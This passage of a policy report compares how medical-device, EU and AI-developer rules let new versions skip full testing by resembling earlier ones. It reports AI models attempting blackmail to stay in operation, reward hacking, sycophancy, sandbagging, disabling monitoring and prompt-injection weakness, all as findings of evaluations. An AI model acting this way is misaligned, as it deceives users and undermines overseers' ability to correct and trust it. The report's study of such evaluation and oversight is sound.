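When the rule compared each version only with the latest one, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% in about nine updates. Among 1,000 sick patients, the program would miss 285 instead of 212. The losses added up to more than the 5-point margin, although each was within it. The policies that compared each version with the first one, or with all earlier ones, kept the loss to about 1 point.

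In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved in ten-round stretches. Comparison with the first version worked badly here because the program had become much better than the original, so it could lose most of its gains and still pass. In a third simulation, the maker retrained a simple model on a growing set of patients, so its proposals tended to improve.

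| Policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals | Average sensitivity, improving proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all, limited bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
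| Compare with all, limited ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Only the two policies with an error budget avoided a serious decline and also kept most of the improvements. Feng and colleagues conclude that such policies can control bio-creep without a large sacrifice. This holds in comparison with the simple tests, which did only about 2 points better when the proposals were improving. But approving everything in that case would have given patients almost 10 points more sensitivity on average, because they would not have had to wait for tests to confirm that each new version was better.

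The policies also depend on fairly stable conditions. In one simulation, the proposed updates were worse on average than the version in use but looked better at certain times, as might happen if the mix of patients changed with the seasons. The data that justified an update no longer applied by the time patients were using it, so the program ended with a sensitivity of 63.3% under the stricter budget policy, compared with 77.3% without any updates.

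The model also assumes that someone finds out the right diagnosis for each new patient. This is feasible for a blood count, which a laboratory can repeat by another method. It is much harder for a test that predicts cancer, because a positive result changes what doctors and patients do next, which may change the outcome the maker needs to observe. Feng and colleagues suggest using automatic rules for a couple of years at a time, with a full expert review in between.

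### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some future changes to a device along with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what it intends to change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a 510(k) device with such a plan must be safe and effective without the changes and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate with them.

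FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** These should be few, specific and possible to test. Retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the program to a subgroup of its existing patients may all qualify. A new intended use does not.
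- **A protocol for making them.** This covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results that a new version must achieve, and how the maker will inform users.
- **An assessment of their impact.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The maker can propose the same update for every hospital or different updates for different sites. Site-specific updates could avoid the trade-off between hospitals that Wu and colleagues found, but the maker would then have many versions to monitor. The FDA will also consider plans under which the software updates itself. If a maker releases a version that has failed the agreed tests, the device generally becomes illegal to sell.

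Suppose the FDA clears a program that finds 87% of blocked arteries in brain scans, with a plan that lets the maker retrain it every three months. Each new version must be tested on new scans to show, with a 5% chance of error, that it still finds more than 82%. That requirement stays the same however many versions follow, so a well-written plan like this one keeps small true losses from adding up beyond it. The legal condition that the device must remain equivalent to its original predicate also supports a fixed standard. But a plan that compared each version only with the last would let small losses add up again, and the statute does not specifically forbid this.

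A bad version could still pass by chance. Over five years the maker in this example would make 20 attempts. If every new version really had a sensitivity of 82%, there would again be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The damage would be limited, because the next version would still have to beat 82% even after a bad version had passed. FDA also recommends testing on data that the program has never seen, generally from different hospitals, which makes it harder to tune a program to the test. However, the statute does not limit the number of attempts or require stricter tests as the number grows. A maker could fill that gap by writing an error budget like that of Feng and colleagues into its plan.

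Like any fixed reference, the 82% requirement leaves later improvements unprotected unless the plan also compares each new version with the best earlier one.

Under the U.S. Code, only the version of a device that the FDA originally cleared can serve as a predicate, not the versions the maker later produced under its plan. This keeps competitors from basing their applications on changes that the agency has not reviewed individually. But the restriction ends once the FDA clears the updated device in a later application. In that review, the agency examines the device's current performance but does not intend to reconsider whether each change made under the plan was adequate. Several years of changes that only the maker has tested can then become part of the predicate for the next device.

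According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator normally requires a new review whenever a maker changes the algorithm. If the maker only retrains it on more data, a review is necessary only when performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Using the registered version as the reference prevents small losses from accumulating unnoticed between reviews. But a maker that tests on fewer patients is less likely to trigger a review. If accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, the difference would usually not be significant with 200 patients for each version, but almost certainly would be with 2,000. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem, because a maker with too little data fails it.

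In the United States, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. The FDA did not finalise its guidance until December of that year, so the figure is weak evidence of how makers have responded to it. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts.

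Nobody has yet shown whether successive versions of AI devices are getting worse. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity, so for most devices an outsider could not compare a new version with its predicate on even these two basic measures.

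## The EU Code of Practice: AI models judged "similarly safe or safer"

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, change even more often than medical software. In the EU, a developer can avoid some outside checks on a new model by showing that it resembles an older one. This rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025 that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the few developers whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm.

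*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory normally carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The signatory then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

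Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces these duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares models separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks.

### Which models can serve as a reference

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set three conditions for a safe reference model.

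The first concerns the model's history. A model qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter came out. A newer model must have completed the full risk assessment, its developer must have judged the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, though the Office does not have to approve the report.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model, including its design, capabilities, safeguards and "propensities" (tendencies to behave in certain ways). The Code treats this condition as met if the developer built the model or has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. A competitor's closed model would therefore rarely qualify. Even with enough information, comparing models from two companies can be difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*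 found that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Such grounds could include a serious incident or new research showing that the original tests missed something.

### When a new model counts as similarly safe

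The developer has to look for ways the new model could cause harm and find none that are "materially different" from those of the reference model. If the reference model could only answer questions about chemistry and the new model can also run laboratory equipment, the new model would probably fail this condition.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference on any relevant light benchmark, a quick standard test of capabilities. A higher score is a warning sign because a model that is better at finding software flaws can also do more damage, whereas in medicine the worry is that a new product performs worse than the old one. The developer may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk.

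The last condition is that the developer knows of no difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

A new flagship model will usually fail the condition on scores, because companies build flagships to be more capable than their earlier models. The exemption is better suited to smaller and cheaper models. The references that qualify by age alone are also of limited use now. The most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model no more capable than those is far behind the current frontier.

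Under the Code, the scores may have only a "negligible margin of error", but developers must also add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement errors. The Code gives no figure for either. On a benchmark of 200 questions where the reference model scores 40%, an equally capable new model would have more than a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 3 points higher. A model that was really 5 points better would have about a one-in-six chance of scoring no higher than the reference. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the developer would need it to score about 8 points lower. With 5,000 questions, a gap of 1.6 points would be enough. A short benchmark therefore needs a wide safety margin, but a developer that only compared the two scores could argue that it had followed the Code.

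### What the developer can skip

If a model counts as similarly safe, its developer does not have to:

- have independent outside experts evaluate it, which the Code otherwise requires as part of the full assessment;
- give outside evaluators free access to it after release, including to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- update its Model Report every six months, as the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models, provided that the model is similarly safe for every risk identified;
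- publish a summary of the Model Report or, if all the company's models are similarly safe, of its general safety framework.

The developer must still identify the risks, run its own state-of-the-art evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also explain in the Model Report how both models meet the conditions in Appendix 2 and why no outside evaluator took part.

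The exemptions therefore differ from those in the 510(k) route. A device maker can usually skip clinical trials, but not the FDA's review. An AI developer still has to test its model, but it can avoid most outside checks, and nobody else has to agree with its comparison before release. Losing those checks matters most when the developer has overlooked something. Boeing's list of differences did not make the importance of MCAS clear, and an outside evaluator would be one of the few people able to notice a similar gap in an AI developer's list.

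### How the text compares with the 510(k) rules

| Question | 510(k) route | Appendix 2 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Can products older than the rule serve as references? | Yes, if on sale before the 1976 law | Yes, if on the market before July 2025 and there is no reason to doubt them |
| How much may the new product differ? | Its technology may differ if this raises no new kind of safety question and it is as safe and effective | Its capabilities may increase slightly if this does not materially increase the risk |
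| Who accepts the comparison? | The FDA, before sale | The developer, though the AI Office can question it later |
| What happens if the reference proves unsafe? | Later devices keep their clearances | The developer has six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements |
| Can the new product become a reference? | Yes | The text leaves this open |

Both systems accept some products that nobody had fully examined. The Code is stricter in one respect, because a reference model needs a reasonably clean record. An AI model with a record as bad as those of the pre-1976 metal hips would lose its status as a reference model. But many of the devices on sale in 1976 had been in use for years, while an AI model released on 9 July 2025 qualifies by age after one day on the market.

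The two tolerances for small differences are broadly similar, and neither has a general numerical limit. Under the Code, though, the developer rather than the regulator makes the first judgement about whether an increase is "minor", and the developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

The Code handles a discredited reference better than the 510(k) route does. Suppose a company releases a small model without outside evaluation because it resembles an older, larger one. In January, researchers discover that the older model helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. The older model no longer counts as a reference, and the company has until July to find another safe reference that the small model resembles. Otherwise it must complete everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation. The makers that had relied on the ProteGen sling faced no such deadline after its recall.

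Six months is still a long time to complete the skipped checks on a product that its maker may replace within the year. Makers of generic drugs get only 30 days to respond. But other parts of the Code can require faster action. A developer must update its Model Report within a reasonable time if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident with "a similar model", has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or take other appropriate measures, even if the six months have not passed.

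### Can a similarly safe model become the next reference?

The Code does not directly address whether a similarly safe model can itself become a reference. Unless it predates the chapter, a reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The six-month rule suggests that a similarly safe model has not completed the full process, because a developer that loses its reference may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of it. If so, a similarly safe model cannot become a reference until its developer has completed those parts.

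A developer could argue that a model can be a reference even if it had no outside evaluation. The chapter requires the full process before any model goes on the market, with no exception for similarly safe ones. The duty to use outside evaluators applies "unless" the model is similarly safe, so a model may have completed everything required of it without them. No clause bars such a model from being a reference.

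The stricter reading is more convincing because it interprets the phrase about exempted parts literally. Samwald and colleagues also state that the whole chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and an unbroken series of exemptions would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

The answer determines whether small increases can add up. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a cyberattack benchmark and the developer treats a gain of 2 points as minor. On the stricter reading, a similarly safe model can score at most 42%, and the developer has to assess some model fully before going higher. On the looser reading, the developer could compare each new model with the one before it, so the fifth could score 50%. Outsiders might not have evaluated any of the five, or even the original if it predates the Code. This would be equivalent to predicate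 creep in medical devices.

### Changes in a model's aims

Two models can have the same capabilities and behave very differently. A developer might retrain a model in a way that leaves its hacking skills unchanged but makes it more willing to deceive users or evade oversight. Capability benchmarks would not show this change, and the model could even look safer if it deliberately did badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires developers to test models in ways that minimise this risk, but it cannot guarantee that they succeed.

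The condition on known differences covers a model's aims. It applies to propensities, and the Code's list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. A new model does not qualify if its developer knows that it deceives people more often than the reference model did and can foresee that this will materially increase the risk.

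But the developer has to know about the difference. Its own evaluations must cover propensities where they are relevant to a risk, but they could miss rare behaviour. Suppose a new model disables its monitoring in one of every 1,000 tasks, while the reference model did so in one of every 100,000. If the developer tries 500 tasks, there is a 61% chance that it sees no such behaviour. The two models would then appear to have the same aims, although the new one misbehaves 100 times as often. The developer would need to try about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

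### Has anyone used these clauses?

No developer is publicly known to have relied on Appendix 2. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers give their justification in the Model Report and do not have to publish even a summary of that report for a similarly safe model. Companies also have their own rules for when a new model needs less testing, such as Anthropic's capability thresholds, and applying those rules is not the same as claiming an exemption under the Code.

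METR, a group that evaluates AI models, expects developers to want this option. Its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has a section on similarly safe models and repeats the exemptions for outside access and six-monthly reviews. METR says the template illustrates what the rules require, but does not believe that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

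The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

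On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their safety duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such incidents could give a developer reason to stop treating a model as a safe reference.

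The Office does not appear to have commented publicly on Appendix 2 since August. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the chapter in detail, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Her criticism applies well to Appendix 2, which relies mostly on words such as "minor", "negligible" and "material" that have no agreed measure.

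The Office could settle some of these questions without rewriting the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may issue guidance on the Code's concepts at any time, and it will review the Code at least every two years. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027.

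## How AI developers decide that a new model needs less testing

The leading AI developers also have their own rules for when a new model needs full safety testing and when an earlier model's results are good enough. In 2025 two developers released updates they expected to behave much like the previous version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4.1 lightly, found few changes and published the comparison. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users.

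### The rule for Claude Opus 4.1

When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it was following Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). This voluntary policy tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment of these capabilities if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. Either of two conditions was enough:

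- **A large gain on tests.** The model's results in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of four times the "effective compute". This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.
- **Six months of accumulated changes.** These included fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and better ways of drawing out its abilities. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no good measure of how much such changes add.

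The policy required no further testing for a model below both limits. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, not with the previous release, so several small improvements could together require a full assessment. Suppose that each new model improves on the one before by a factor of 1.8 in effective compute. The first is 1.8 times ahead of the last fully assessed model, the second 3.2 times and the third 5.8 times. The third passes the threshold of four, so it needs a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with the previous release, none of the three would have reached the threshold.

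The time limit was previously three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it missed this deadline by three days in one round of evaluations, and that in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change was reasonable, because a hurried test can easily miss what a model is able to do, but it also doubled the time that small changes could accumulate before anyone had to examine them together.

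The choice of reference model made no difference for Opus 4.1 because Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was both its immediate predecessor and the last fully assessed model. Opus 4.1 met neither of the policy's conditions for requiring new evaluations.

### What the lighter tests found

The rule concerned dangerous capabilities and did not settle how thoroughly Anthropic should check whether the new model was as well aligned as the old one. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company expected Opus 4.1 to behave largely like the old model because of how it was built, so it ran only a light check for large, unexpected changes.

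An automated auditor based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models: Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations lasted 24 to 64 turns and started from 290 scenarios, most of them extreme. In some, the auditor asked for help acquiring nuclear weapons, and in others the model had an opportunity to modify its own safeguards. Anthropic scored every conversation on eight traits, including deception and cooperation with misuse.

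Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4, and most other traits hardly changed. Opus 4.1 seemed slightly more likely to suspect that it was being tested, which Anthropic found concerning because it could make the results less reliable. In a separate scenario, where blackmail was the model's only way to stay in operation, both models attempted it at similarly high rates, so the new model's similarity to the old one was not reassuring.

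The sample of 1,160 conversations was big enough to reveal a large shift, but it could miss a rare fault. If a model misbehaved in one of every 1,000 such conversations, the sample would have a 31% chance of containing no cases. An auditor based on the previous model might also overlook some of the same problems as the new model.

The clearest signs of decline came from tests of reward hacking, which means gaming a task instead of solving it. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that simply prints the answers needed to pass the program's tests.

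| How often the model gamed the task | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems that invite cheating, judged by an automated monitor | 9% | 12% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
| Impossible coding tasks with minimal instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible coding tasks with instructions not to cheat | 19% | 18% |
| First training environment | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 2% | 3% |

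The six rates average 18% for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, although Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on four tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to game tasks in real use.

The 19% for Opus 4 is a correction of the 5% Anthropic originally published. Comparing the new model's 18% with the old system card would therefore have wrongly suggested a large increase. An error in the other direction could have hidden a real one. Running both models through the same tests guards against such errors, and is much easier with software than with an implant or an aircraft.

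Anthropic also ran automated tests of dangerous capabilities, though the rule did not require them. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems, up from 16.6. The threshold for concern was half of the problems, or 21. A fixed threshold like this catches gradual increases, and two more gains of the same size would have crossed it.

The company left out tests that need people, such as trials of how much a model helps someone with a dangerous task. It also relied on governments' earlier assessments of Opus 4 instead of arranging new government testing before release.

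This was a fairly good comparison. Anthropic had assessed the reference model thoroughly three months earlier, tested both models side by side and published the results on which the new model did worse. The main weakness was the lack of outside testing, because outsiders might have looked for changes that Anthropic did not expect.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI described its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and, three days later, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, and expected this one to be fairly subtle.

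OpenAI updates a model by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then by rewarding answers that score well. Its staff test many small changes to this process separately and combine the promising ones. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up.

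Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up ratings probably made this worse, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over a few people's impressions.

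The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version complimented users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

As with the 737 MAX's MCAS software, separate checks on OpenAI's update missed what several changes would do together. But OpenAI did test the finished model as a whole. Its tests did not measure what had changed, and the user trial was biased towards approval because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them. More testing of the same kind would probably have led to the same decision. OpenAI could also undo its mistake within days, while Boeing could not.

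OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for a recent version of GPT-4o, where lower is better.

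Anthropic's rule would not have required a full assessment of such an update either, unless six months had passed. Flattery is not a dangerous capability, and a model can become much more flattering without becoming more capable. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.1 did not score sycophancy directly, but staff who read some of the conversations thought both models showed it to a similar degree.

### How Anthropic's rule has changed

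Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Early versions had committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from all the company's public models and some that only its staff use.

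Anthropic still compares models between these reports, but the result now determines what it must publish rather than whether it must run a full set of tests.

| Version of the policy | Models used as the reference | Condition | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Four times the effective compute, or six months of changes | Carry out a new comprehensive assessment |
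| 3.0 (February 2026) | Those in the most recent Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Publish how the new model affects that report's analysis |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Those in the most recent Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Publish how the new model affects that report's analysis |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Publish an analysis of the new model's risks |

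Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the clause on public models and changed the one on internal models. In Version 3.0, the test was whether an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. In Version 3.1, it was whether the model could pose risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report.

The larger change is that the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the reference to be any model whose risks the company has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. This wording seems to date from version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 quoted it two days later. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest when it updated its page about the policy on 2 December 2026.

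The new wording avoids some pointless work. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in February and a detailed analysis of a much stronger model in April. In May it releases a third model, weaker than the April model but much stronger than those in the report. The old wording would have required Anthropic to write another discussion of abilities it had just analysed.

Under the new wording, the reference may come from a less thorough analysis. Anthropic says it aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards, but a short document based mostly on automated tests, like the one for Opus 4.1, could probably now serve as a reference. The clause also joins biological and chemical weapons, serious misalignment and automated research with "or". If the clause is read literally, a public analysis of just one of these risks might be enough to make a model a reference for all three. The EU's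 Code avoids this problem by requiring a separate comparison for each risk.

The reference model can also change with every release. If each model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, the fourth has about five times that of the starting model, and the 2025 rule would have required a full assessment by then. The current clause gives no figure for "significantly", so Anthropic could publish an analysis of each model, use each model as the reference for the next, and never find one "significantly more capable".

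The regular Risk Reports limit this drift. In each one, Anthropic must assess the remaining risk in absolute terms, not just the change since the last report, so small increases can go without a full public account for only a few months. Internal models involve a further delay, because Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

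### Claude Opus 4.8 and its two references

In May 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.7 and the most capable Claude model available to the general public. Anthropic judged that it did not go beyond the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model not on general release, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not raise the risk from misalignment beyond what the company had already found for Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview and seemed about as well aligned as Opus 4.7.

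This looks rather like the metal hip whose features came from different predicates, but the evidence is better. Anthropic tested the complete new model, and the model's system card is more than 240 pages long, compared with 22 for Opus 4.1. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested it. Anthropic used the earlier models mainly to interpret the results.

Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, and was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. In several settings, however, it was more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the model. Anthropic found that its other safeguards made up for this in practice. Anthropic also saw hints that the model was reasoning about how its answers would be graded.

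A weaker model can still bring new risks if more people use it. Because Opus 4.8 was on general release, Anthropic had to consider whether the model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. Anthropic could not determine this by comparing the model's capabilities with those of Mythos Preview, so it analysed these possibilities separately.

Anthropic had also changed its definition of one danger. Under the older policy, a model met the definition if it could significantly help a skilled team make biological or chemical weapons capable of far more destruction than past catastrophes. Version 3.3 instead covers models that could replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic regards this as a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments still hold. If it were a change in substance, the old analyses would be weaker evidence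 about new models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The other three come from experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. But the report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, experience with earlier models would be of little help.

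### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also replaced numerical triggers for new evaluations with general descriptions. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

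The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. The last condition is awkward because a developer has to test an update to discover an unexpected gain. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would not have met this condition, because its problem was not a gain in capability.

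Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

There are good reasons to drop numerical limits. Anthropic's rule depended on effective compute, but the company had described measuring it as an open research question, and a precise limit is less useful when nobody can measure the quantity well. Still, a numerical limit commits the company in advance, and outsiders can more easily challenge a claim that a model has less than four times the reference model's effective compute than a claim that its gains are not "material".

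Whether a developer considers a model "frontier" can also determine whether it publishes safety findings. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. A day earlier, it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing.

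OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, later defended the decision. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which came out two days after GPT-4.1. This is a reasonable argument about dangerous capabilities but a poor one about behaviour, because the flattering version of GPT-4o, released 11 days after GPT-4.1, was also no more intelligent than o3.

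In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These checks should make OpenAI less likely to release an update just because it scores well on standard tests. But a safety case can still rely on similarity to an earlier model, so much depends on how closely reviewers question that similarity.

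### Who checks the developer's judgement?

Under all these rules, the company decides whether its model has changed enough to matter. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only in certain cases, such as when the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

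Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, also feared that the February 2026 policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm (Perrigo, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). A fixed threshold at which the company had to stop would have provided such a moment.

Anthropic answers in version 3.0 that detailed lists of required safeguards had proved too rigid, though it concedes that its more flexible approach leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a good risk assessment. It also argues that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Even if that is true, Painter's worry remains, because the danger could still rise slowly across the whole industry.

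Outsiders with better access could test the company's judgement more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators. They could see training changes that a system card leaves out and dispute a finding that a new model is not significantly more capable.

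Anthropic can also hold models back when its policy does not require it. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

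## Does the argument carry over to AI alignment?

The stepwise alignment argument works like a proof by induction. The starting case is a model that is already aligned, and the step is the claim that a slightly different successor to an aligned model will also be aligned. If both hold, developers could move from today's models to far more powerful ones without ever having to align a system much more capable than one they already trust.

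Few defenders of the argument rely on resemblance alone. They expect people, the earlier model or both to test and correct each successor, which makes the argument much stronger. But a check that works on one model may fail on the next, and the argument would then depend on resemblance alone.

### What its defenders propose

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed an early version called iterated amplification. A person works with many copies of an AI assistant, and together they can do more than any one could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to do what the team did, give the person many copies of the new assistant, and repeat. This way, nobody has to oversee a system far more capable than their own team.

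Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that small errors need not grow from one system to its successor. A corrigible agent, as he defines it, helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents with slightly wrong values would build successors with the same wrong values, but a corrigible agent would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it understood them imperfectly, so it would try to reduce the error. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. He grants that his account is informal and that some small changes could still throw a system off course.

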